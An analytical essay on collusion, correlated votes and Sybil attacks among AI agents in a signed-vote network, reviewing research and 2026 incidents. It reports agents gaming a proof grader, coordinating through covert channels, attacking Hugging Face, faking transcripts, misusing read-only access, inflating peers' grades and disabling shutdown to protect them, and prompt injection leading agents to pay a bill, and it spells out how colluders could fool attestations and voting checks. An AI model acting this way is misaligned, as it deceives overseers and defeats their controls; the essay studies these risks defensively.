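Votes are most strongly correlated when they come from copies of one model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on fact-checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. They estimated "latent" correlations, which are between hidden scores assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no votes and can't simply replace ρ in the formula above. Repeated votes by one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly more accurate than a single vote. Open-weight models from different families had a latent correlation of roughly 0.6. If each agent is right 80% of the time, Li and Hai's formula for that correlation gives an error rate of about 14% even for an infinitely large committee, compared with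 20% for one agent. As the correlation approaches 1, a vote of 20 agents becomes equivalent to asking one, whether the rule requires 11 votes or all 20.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting by majority answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

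AIGA's failsafe is exposed to the same problem. If 20 agents share an internal policy that misclassifies a legitimate shutdown as an anomaly, they can supply 16 votes against the shutdown without colluding.

### Experiments with dishonest minorities

The classical results also assume that honest participants follow the protocol exactly, which language models often fail to do when they try to reach agreement by conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

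Berdoz and colleagues found that even without dishonest agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% with the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Telling the 14B agents that dishonest agents might be present reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. When the researchers added between one and four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones, the success rate fell sharply with just one. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a corrupted result, although the eight honest agents alone could always have supplied the two-thirds vote. The dishonest agents could not even equivocate, since each had to send the same message to everyone.

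*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a remedy in a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the dishonest agents pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down. With four dishonest agents, the group was within the classical bound, since 19 ≥ 3 × 4 + 1, yet it reached agreement in only 0% to 50% of trials, depending on how much randomness the models' settings allowed. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that a model will follow one when asked to cooperate. Anand and Pappas then had ordinary code discard the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, removing as many from each end as there were dishonest agents. Agreement rose to between 90% and 100% of trials. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and the attackers favoured extreme values, which the filter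 removes. The filter would also do little for a yes-or-no vote, since removing equal numbers of yes and no votes leaves the same side ahead. Even so, the result suggests that in the 20-agent network, ordinary code should count the votes and decide when voting ends, while the models choose how to vote.

Debate over factual questions gives dishonest agents a chance to persuade honest ones. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, and then an orchestrator gave the final answer. The table shows how often dishonest agents turned a correct final answer into a wrong one.

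| Dishonest agents out of five | All push the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Three dishonest agents were more than twice as effective when they coordinated. When three agents equivocated instead, giving different answers to different peers, they succeeded only 5.7% of the time. The samples are small, since 28.3% is 15 questions out of 53.

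Under a simple majority vote, three colluders out of five could have won every time. They did much worse here because the orchestrator could also weigh the agents' evidence. Honest agents that began with the right answer also seldom switched to a wrong one (at most 3.26% did). But that figure understates the colluders' influence because it omits honest agents that became unsure. On one question, two honest agents began with the correct answer, "Avatar", while three colluders insisted on "Endgame". After the debate, one honest agent called the question inconclusive, the other called it ambiguous, and the orchestrator chose "Endgame". When a decision needs 16 of 20 votes, an agent that loses confidence and abstains helps block it as much as one that votes no.

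Debate can also spread a mistake that a single agent would not have made. In another test, Liu and colleagues asked the agents only to update an address, but an instruction planted in a file led them to a bill. Two of the five initially recommended paying it. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent facing the same attack only updated the address. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also found that pressure from a majority makes agents less likely to correct errors independently. Having agents commit to their votes before they see anyone else's would reduce this pressure.

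Newer models resisted collusion better. With three colluders out of five, the share of correct answers that turned wrong fell from 28.3% for GPT-4o to 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. In each case the orchestrator ran the same model as the agents, so some of the improvement may come from the orchestrator judging the evidence better. When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. A peer-to-peer network has no orchestrator to compromise, but also none to overrule a dishonest majority, so each honest agent has to examine the evidence before it votes.

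## How agents can collude with validly signed messages

Suppose agents 1 to 5 in the 20-agent network belong to five different operators and have agreed to collude. They don't need to forge anything, because their own heartbeats, votes and attestations pass the same checks as an honest member's.

### Heartbeats

Agent 5's job is to check invoices against deliveries. It stops checking and approves every invoice from one favoured company, but keeps sending heartbeats. Their signatures are valid and their sequence numbers rise as they should, so the honest members believe that agent 5 is still doing its job. If agent 5 had signed some heartbeats in advance, agent 1 could even broadcast them while agent 5 was offline.

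Pelto tries to close this gap by requiring regular scans of an agent's output as well as heartbeats. After a grace period of two missed scans, the agent's trust score falls sharply. Each scan request must include the result of about a million hash calculations, and scanners must reject very repetitive text, so agent 5 can't easily meet the requirement by submitting a stream of single characters. But it can still submit a few sensible paragraphs unrelated to the invoices. Exposing agent 5 would require a record of its work that the coalition doesn't control, such as the warehouse's own list of deliveries.

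The five can also stop responding at the same time. The honest members may then conclude that a cloud provider has failed, and postpone a decision that the coalition wanted to delay. A missing message has no signature to verify. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for catching misbehaviour in networks that no single party runs. It marks a computer that doesn't answer only as suspected, and clears it once it responds. Under Pelto's similar rule for missed heartbeats, the five could skip a vote and be back in good standing minutes later. The cloud provider's logs would show whether their machines had been down.

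### Votes

Five colluders can't pass a proposal alone, but they can supply the last five of the 16 votes required when 11 honest members support it and four oppose it. The colluders can also trade votes. For example, agent 1's operator may want the network to buy its data service, while agent 2's wants a larger share of the budget. Each colluder votes for the others' proposals whatever their merits, so every such proposal starts with five votes.

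The five can block a proposal by abstaining. This is safer for them than voting no, because a no vote leaves signed evidence of opposition, while a missing vote may be mistaken for a technical fault.

A bloc vote deceives the honest members who read 16 yes votes as 16 separate judgments, even though every key belongs to a member, every signature matches the proposal, and no key votes twice. The signatures also make vote trading easier, because agent 1 can check that agent 2 voted as promised. Human elections use secret ballots partly to deny vote buyers this proof, but in an agent network a secret ballot would also make it harder for investigators to find out which agents voted together.

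Voting records over many rounds can reveal a bloc, but agents that have similar interests or run the same model may also vote alike without colluding. Payments between operators, or votes that contradict documents the voter had just read, would be stronger evidence of vote trading.

### Attestations

Colluders can use attestations to raise one another's standing or damage an honest member's. Checking the signatures doesn't prevent either. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) defines a format for signed digital claims, which has since become a web standard (W3C, *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, 2025). The 2023 document warns that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

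Valid ratings can easily mislead on ERC-8004, a protocol for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) studied more than 150,000 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The registry stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but anyone else can rate it without having dealt with it. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one extra perfect rating would be enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. Submitting that rating would typically cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the chain.

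A false accusation can take just as little effort. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating may be as low as −10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

The victims are the clients who rely on the scores, and the best evidence against the reviewers is how their wallets were funded. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds and flagged wallets that shared a source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum and 86.8% on Base had no valid ratings left. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated customers may withdraw money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also rated many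 agents with the same scores and labels. Such a group may be a coalition or one person with many wallets.

In AIGA, colluders can harm an honest member by withholding signatures, without accusing it of anything. Agent 12 needs signatures from more than 75% of its 19 peers, or at least 15, to replace its key. If agents 1 to 5 refuse, it can get only 14. Aylward provides no fallback for this case, so agent 12 is left with a key that the rules require it to replace. A log of agent 12 correctly proving its identity to all 19 peers would show that the refusals had no basis.

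Pelto's protocol allows another indirect attack. Every agent's trust score decays over time, at a rate proportional to

1 + w₁R + w₂D

where R measures how busy the network is, D is the fraction of active agents with abnormal scan results, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If the five colluders deliberately submit strange text to the scanners, D rises to at least 5/20 = 0.25, and trust in the honest members decays faster too. The colluders damage their own scores as well, so this makes sense only if they have less to lose.

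*Breaking the Secret* (2026) considers a remedy for direct false accusations in teams of embodied agents, such as robots. An agent that reports collusion must put down a deposit, which it forfeits if verification rejects the report. But the deposit discourages false reports only if the verifier has evidence from outside the coalition.

### Five members vouch for one another

Suppose each of the five colluders now signs a separate statement for each of the other four, saying that it is doing its job properly. This makes 5 × 4 = 20 attestations, and all 20 signatures verify. Agent 5 is still approving false invoices but has four attestations. Agent 12, which is honest but has worked closely with only two peers, has two. A newcomer who counts attestations will prefer agent 5.

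If the network required four attestations for sensitive work, all five colluders would qualify using only each other's attestations. Requiring five would force them to recruit a sixth member or mislead an honest agent.

A peer might notice that every agent vouching for agent 5 belongs to the same small group. This is a reason to investigate, but five honest agents that always work together could produce the same 20 statements. Comparing the invoices agent 5 approved with the warehouse's deliveries would show whether the group is colluding.

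AIGA's 75% rule offers less protection here than it seems to. To replace its key, agent 5 needs 15 signatures, and its accomplices can provide only four. The other 11 should be easy to get, because Aylward asks peers to verify the agent's current identity, not its conduct, and agent 5 is using its real identity.

Pelto's protocol would disregard all 20 attestations because statements by peers don't count toward full trust. A new agent needs attestations from at least three independent scanners to become fully trusted. Pelto chose this rule to keep compromised members from vouching for new malicious ones. The colluders would have to deceive or corrupt the scanners instead.

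### Does signed identity mitigate collusion?

Aylward claims that AIGA mitigates peer collusion by requiring agents to sign all heartbeats, votes and attestations with their long-term keys. Each signature combines two algorithms, one designed to withstand quantum computers, and a message is valid only if both parts verify.

Colluding agents 1 to 5 can't sign for honest members such as agent 12, so they can't cast its vote or invent praise from it. They have to win over honest members instead.

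Signatures also let others trace a record to its signer. In AIGA, the protected kernel signs every entry in an agent's log and includes a hash of the previous entry, so any change to an old entry can be detected. In PeerReview, each computer keeps such a log of the messages it sends and receives, and any other computer can request the log and replay it through a reference copy of the program. If the copy behaves differently, the log proves that its owner broke the protocol. A computer that followed the protocol can use its log to refute a false accusation.

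Once investigators have such proof, they can punish the operator. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent's key to the verified legal identity of its owner, so that someone is accountable for whatever the agent signs. AIGA's penalties include fines, loss of insurance cover, and a quarantine in which cloud and internet providers refuse to serve the agent. These penalties could deter operators from joining a coalition.

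Punishing colluders, however, requires distinguishing their messages from honest ones, which a signature can't do. Any member may vote yes for any reason. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that their system can enforce only a protocol's explicit rules. In their example, users of a shared storage system declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow a contribution of zero, their system can't expose users who declare zero. Vote trading similarly goes unexposed if the protocol has no rule about members' reasons for voting.

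PeerReview has three other limitations that matter for AI agents:

- **It needs deterministic programs**, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. A language model may answer differently each time, so a replay that produces a no where agent 5 voted yes doesn't prove dishonesty. Replay can still check the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that counts votes.
- **It can't verify reports about the outside world**, such as a weather station's account of the wind.
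- **It needs an honest witness.** If agent 1 breaks a rule only in a message to agent 2, and agent 2 covers for it, the others can't expose agent 1. If two operators make their deal by telephone, the network's logs contain no trace of it.

Punishment may also come too late. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability alone is not enough when a fault has irreversible effects, such as a cash machine paying out money. Someone also has to decide who is guilty. If expelling a member took the same 75% vote, the five colluders could protect one another, because the other 15 members would be one vote short. AIGA avoids this by giving the authority the power to quarantine. But the grounds it lists are failed certification, repeated violations and failed integrity checks, and a coalition can vote within the rules without triggering any of them.

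Signed identity therefore prevents impersonation and helps hold colluders responsible once other evidence has exposed them. It does not by itself mitigate collusion among genuine members, as Aylward claims. Tomašev and colleagues, who also want strong cryptographic identities, list collusion detection and penalties as separate requirements. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, likewise treats stolen keys and collusion between agents as different threats.

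### Planned, induced and correlated misconduct

Suppose agents 1 to 5 all vote to pay a false invoice. Their signed votes would look the same whether they had planned it, an outsider had manipulated them, or they had independently made the same mistake.

If the five planned it, their operators may have made a deal, or the agents may have done so without their operators' knowledge. *Colosseum* (2026) studies teams that are supposed to share a goal but include agents with hidden objectives, which may be encoded in the model's weights. Messages between colluders may also carry signals that other readers don't notice.

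Alternatively, an outsider may have planted an instruction in the invoice telling any agent that reads it to approve payment. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) distinguishes misconduct that spreads between agents from misconduct that agents pick up from a shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website. Cutting communication between agents could stop the first kind but not the second, which can affect agents that have never exchanged a message. In both cases, investigators can use the signed votes to identify the five hijacked agents, but not whoever wrote the instruction. Fining the operators would punish people who intended no harm, though it might encourage them to protect their agents better.

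It's also possible that all five agents run the same model and it misreads this type of invoice. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) counts some coordination without communication as "tacit" collusion, for example when it emerges from shared incentives. A shared misreading involves no coordination but has the same effect on the vote.

Models may also share a tendency to protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved in ways that protected another model, although nobody had given them that goal. According to a summary in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), one form of misbehavior was inflating a peer's evaluation score to keep it above the shutdown threshold. The original study does not claim that the models had social motives. Still, five agents with this tendency could produce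 20 undeserved attestations without agreeing to do so.

An investigator could try to separate these explanations by giving a fresh copy of agent 5 the same invoice, but no messages from the other four. If the copy still votes yes, agent 5 didn't need an agreement to do so. If it votes no once the investigator removes a suspicious passage from the invoice, that passage probably caused the yes vote. If it votes yes only after reading messages from the other agents, those messages need further examination. The investigator would have to repeat each test many times because the model's answers vary. Even then, a copy with a hidden objective might vote yes on its own, which could make a planned fraud look like an innocent mistake.

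## What has been observed when AI agents coordinate

The coalition of agents 1 to 5 is a made-up example, but in 2026 researchers recorded several groups of real agents coordinating in ways their operators did not intend. *Colosseum* classifies such cases by comparing the collusion that the agents' prompts specify, λ_spec, with the collusion that appears in their behaviour, λ_emp. If λ_spec = 0 and λ_emp > 0, the collusion is unprompted. If λ_spec > 0 but λ_emp ≈ 0, the agents have colluded only on paper, meaning that their prompts called for collusion but their behaviour hardly shows it.

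In the incidents below, agents coordinated without any operator asking them to. These incidents are evidence of how readily agents coordinate, but none of the networks required agents to sign statements about one another, so we can't tell from them whether agents could defeat a system of signed peer attestations.

### An exploit in a shared library

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved, and forbade them to bypass the checks on their proofs. The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the platform copied every proof the automatic grader accepted.

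The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the grader blocked four Lean commands but not local notation, which gives symbols a new meaning within a file. An agent could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing the theorem's text.

After about an hour, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found the flaw, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out the trick and copied it. They passed it on in messages only later, so much of the spread was imitation and needed no agreement. Signatures on the library's entries would not have helped, because the grader really had accepted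 those proofs.

Exploiters, who ignored the ban, made up 9% of the agents, and converts, who cheated after hesitating, made up 5%. Another 24% were whistleblowers, and the remaining 62% never noticed the exploit. The converts had seen others cheat without being punished. They also had a reason to hurry, because the first accepted proof closed each problem to everyone else.

Whistleblowers outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14 but couldn't stop the cheating. One agent, prover-beta, audited the library and warned three peers. Another, prover-rho, used its own test file to confirm the flaw, declined to exploit it and posted a public warning. Several agents reported the flaw through a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

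A vote might not have saved them either. Under a 75% rule, removing a false proof would take 76 votes out of 100. If the cheaters voted against removal, the 24 whistleblowers would have had to persuade 52 of the 62 agents that hadn't noticed anything, in less than half an hour. The whistleblowers did have unusually good evidence, since any agent could run prover-rho's test for itself. An agent that suspects a peer of neglecting its invoices seldom has such conclusive evidence.

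All 100 agents ran the same model and competed for the same problems, so the proportions may not carry over to other groups. One whistleblower, prover-phi, suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, which may have affected its behavior. The general pattern did recur in independent runs, according to The Next Web.

DeepMind's researchers conclude that operators should give agents open, monitored channels. According to The Indian Express, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. The experiment gives their recommendation some support, because prover-beta could discover the fraud only by reading the library. But the library had also spread the exploit, and the complaints were useless without anyone to read them. The better evidence for the claim about hidden channels comes from OpenAI.

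### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a program by using one specified weakness. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible.

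METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to read the records. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise noticed that it could create folders in a software store that all the agents used, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder and used the name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

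The agents soon divided the work. One agent, which had a large budget left, issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Agents also posted HOLD to ask others to wait, and VETO to block a plan. Silence counted as consent on the board, unlike in the 20-agent network's votes. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and took over. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes to a riskier plan, and went ahead when none arrived.

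Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments for the group. Penalties could deter such agents less than agents that care only about their own results. But the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and so little to lose. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high.

Much of this work rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check not only each flag but also how they had obtained it. They had worked out how to compute the flags within hours, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they thought computed flags would fail this check and did not use them. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR's understanding is that the computed flags would have passed. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6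 Sol, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

#### Signatures among the colluders

Any agent could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. In response, an agent with the handle CDA23 posted an Ed25519 public key and began digitally signing its messages, and others did the same. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

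The signing scheme linked each message to whoever had first claimed a handle, but nothing established who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR believes CDA23 mainly wanted to prove that its orders to hold, proceed or stop were its own. The signatures therefore protected the colluders from impersonation by one another but, like any valid signatures, did not make the collusion harder.

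The agents signed plans, questions and orders, but not assessments of their peers' conduct. The closest they came to a peer attestation was a post in which one agent said it had verified another's signatures.

The records of the agents' actions were less secure. The group developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands faked this way. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. Signing such a transcript afterwards would only preserve the false entry.

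#### How strong was the influence of peers?

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. METR found that these agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the 1,200 agents on the board were a small share of those OpenAI had launched. Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, and may have welcomed a justification.

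Training is another possible explanation. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to assist an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents. If so, some of them may have treated a peer's request as a legitimate instruction. A few agents resisted, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

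METR could not determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and by 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they work with distinct, long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

METR's evidence is extensive but imperfect. The three investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about the text.

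### Answers pooled on an old wiki

A few weeks earlier, agents had used a public website in a similar way. Collusion.wiki reports about 18,000 posts, most of them on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

The researchers infer from the posts that each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. It had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so knowing the next question in advance helped an agent a great deal. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to use that access to write.

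The agents began by posting useful links on 24 May. On 16 June they started addressing one another directly. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name started with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

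The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. Of the roughly 17,000 edits on the main wiki, 98.5% came from addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually requested the edited page within minutes. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI appeared on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. Clark reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

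The agents' reasoning is less clear because the researchers could read only the posts. They don't know whether the exercise was part of training or testing, and they can't tell from the posts alone how much the sharing improved the agents' answers. The more than 3,700 names aren't a reliable count of agents, because an agent could choose any name, or several.

However many agents there were, they apparently had a single operator. So did DeepMind's 100 agents and the agents in the ExploitGym tests. Copies of one model with the same task have an obvious reason to share answers, but agents that work for competing companies might not. Anderson also describes this behaviour outside OpenAI's models, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute where copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across separate runs.

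### False reports about a peer

In these incidents, agents shared answers and work, which is different from giving a false attestation for a peer. The closest test of false attestation is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in which models were asked to assess another agent that faced shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication, describes the set-up. In one scenario, a model scores 20 of a peer's answers, and the company will retire the peer if the score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that deserve to fail. In another, the model must grade a year of financial results from A to C. The results show steady losses, so an honest grade is a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown.

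The model is told only how well it and the peer have worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In the original study, models protected even uncooperative peers, and cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%. But this is the highest figure across several kinds of misbehaviour, including disabling a shutdown mechanism and copying a peer's weights to another server, so it isn't necessarily the rate at which models give false grades.

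The replication covered five of the original eight models and confirmed the direction of the effect for most scenarios, but not its size. How closely the rates matched depended on the model:

- **GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5** came within 10 percentage points of the original figures.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** differed by more than 20 points. When the original authors ran it again with an unchanged set-up, they too got different results from those they had published.

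The amount of reasoning also mattered. More of it made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. A rate measured for a model in one configuration is therefore a poor guide to how often its attestations would be false in another.

The replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and found no significant difference across four models. The models were apparently not acting out of loyalty to other AIs. They may be reluctant to give a grade that will harm someone, in which case they might be more honest when nothing serious depends on their answer.

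Leniency is still a problem for networks that rely on agents to report one another's failures, and it may be hard to measure. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded their peers accurately when they thought humans were watching but altered the scores when they thought nobody was. However, the peer in these experiments did not ask for help or offer anything in return, so the experiments tested one-sided favouritism, not an agreement between agents to vouch for each other.

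### Following teammates who break a rule

An agent may also go along with others without any agreement. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* reports an experiment by Check Point, the security company where its author, Laurmaa, is a research engineer. The tested agent, part of a finance team, had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions forbade it to open. The correct response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board of scripted updates from ten teammates.

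In the main test, some teammates promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder.

| Teammates who changed their minds | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 98% |

Open persuasion reduced violations instead. In a separate series, the violation rate fell from a baseline of 33% to 11% when teammates insisted that the ban was over, to 9% when they argued that breaking the ban was worth it, and to 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour. Laurmaa suggests that an argument is easier to recognise as pressure than a change of mind, which looks like new information.

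If that is right, the agent may have inferred from its teammates' behaviour that the rule no longer applied, which is a more reasonable mistake than going along with the majority. The figures also come from a single, unnamed model, and the researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which made the agent easy to sway. Check Point sells software that controls what agents may do, and the article ends by recommending it. The results may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the test with several models.

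The finding suggests that agents 1 to 5 in the 20-agent network could influence a vote without false signatures or direct appeals. They could publicly oppose a proposal and then announce, one after another, that they now support it. Honest members that followed them might not say why. In more than 400 violations after at least one teammate had changed its mind, the tested agent never mentioned a teammate, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. An investigator would therefore need a record of the messages each agent had read before it voted.

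### Replacing one colluder

Replacing an identified colluder may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied agents that had learned to collude for a reward. They continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had stopped. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent continued its part in the collusion. If the reward was still available, collusion formed again around that agent, even when the newcomer ran a different model.

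Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, and so did making it possible to satisfy the rule they had been breaking. A partial memory was often enough to keep the collusion going. If the 20-agent network expelled only agent 5, agents 1 to 4 would still remember the arrangement and could try to recruit agent 5's replacement. Making rules possible to satisfy might also help in other cases, because many of the ExploitGym agents, like the agent in Laurmaa's test, had tasks they could not complete within the rules. But an honest alternative isn't always enough. Laurmaa's agent was free to report that it was blocked, and it still opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate had changed its mind.

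## Sybil attacks, and when they require stolen keys

Agents 1 to 5 had to reach an agreement, and any of them could later break it or report the others. A party that secretly controls five identities doesn't need to recruit partners or worry that they will betray it. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this attack after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

Douceur was writing about networks that rely on redundancy for protection. If a user stores copies of a file on three strangers' computers, one dishonest stranger can't destroy the file. But if a single attacker is posing as all three strangers, the extra copies give no protection. Voting has the same weakness, because 16 yes votes mean little if one party cast them all.

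### What a stranger can prove about itself

Conditions in Douceur's model favor defenders because every message arrives within a known time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and nobody can break standard cryptography. Even so, a member can learn about a newcomer only from an authority it trusts, its own tests, or reports from other members.

Two newcomers can prove directly that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. One of Douceur's tests is a puzzle in which a member sends each newcomer a large random number, and the newcomer has to find two more numbers such that a hash of all three ends in a set number of zeros. The only known way to solve it is to try many candidates, so a computer that can solve just one puzzle before the deadline can present just one identity.

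Douceur proves that such tests have two limits:

- **Unequal computers.** If the attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest computer that the network wants to admit, it can pass as ρ members (rounded down).
- **Unequal timing.** Unless all newcomers take the test at once, an attacker can solve one puzzle, then the next, and so collect any number of identities.

The first limit has become severe for hash puzzles. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the fastest hardware has an advantage of a thousand to ten million times, because graphics cards and specialised chips can try many candidates in parallel. They propose a verifiable delay function instead, which is a calculation whose steps must be done in sequence but whose result is quick to check. In every period, each identity must complete a new calculation by the same deadline. The calculation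 depends on the identity's own key and a random value published at the start of the period, so an attacker can't do the work early or reuse one result for several identities.

Keeping s identities active for T periods then takes at least sT/A times the resources an honest member uses in one period. A is the speed advantage of the attacker's hardware, which Maleki and colleagues put at 2 to 8 for ordinary processors and about 28 for a hypothetical special-purpose chip. This would hamper an attacker who wants a million identities but hardly hinder one who wants a hundred, because with A = 8 a hundred identities take about 13 processors, and Maleki and colleagues estimate the processor time at less than one cent per identity per month.

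### Vouching for newcomers

If members can't test every newcomer themselves, they may rely on one another's attestations. Suppose the 20-agent network admits any new key that five members vouch for. Five dishonest members can then admit an unlimited number of false identities, because the rule doesn't limit how many keys they can vouch for. Douceur proves that this holds for any required number of vouching members, if that many members are dishonest.

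Agents 1 to 5 can therefore turn their minority into a majority. At the start they can block a proposal but need 11 honest votes to pass one. Once they have admitted 41 false identities, they control 46 of 61 votes, or 75.4%, and can pass any proposal. This takes 41 × 5 = 205 signatures, which a laptop can produce in a fraction of a second. Every attestation is valid, and the colluders have stolen no keys.

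Fewer than q dishonest members may be enough if they have powerful computers. Douceur shows that f attackers succeed if their combined resources match those of q + f members with the minimum resources. With q = 5, two attackers with the computing power of seven such members can pass five resource tests under different names. Those five identities can then vouch for as many others as the attackers want.

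Honest members can also admit false identities if they test newcomers at different times. In a network of 20 honest members, an attacker with one ordinary computer could introduce itself to members 1 to 5 as A, to members 6 to 10 as B, and so on, ending up with four identities, each vouched for by five honest members. If each dishonest party can hold four identities, a network that could withstand a quarter of its identities being false can withstand only a sixteenth of its parties being dishonest.

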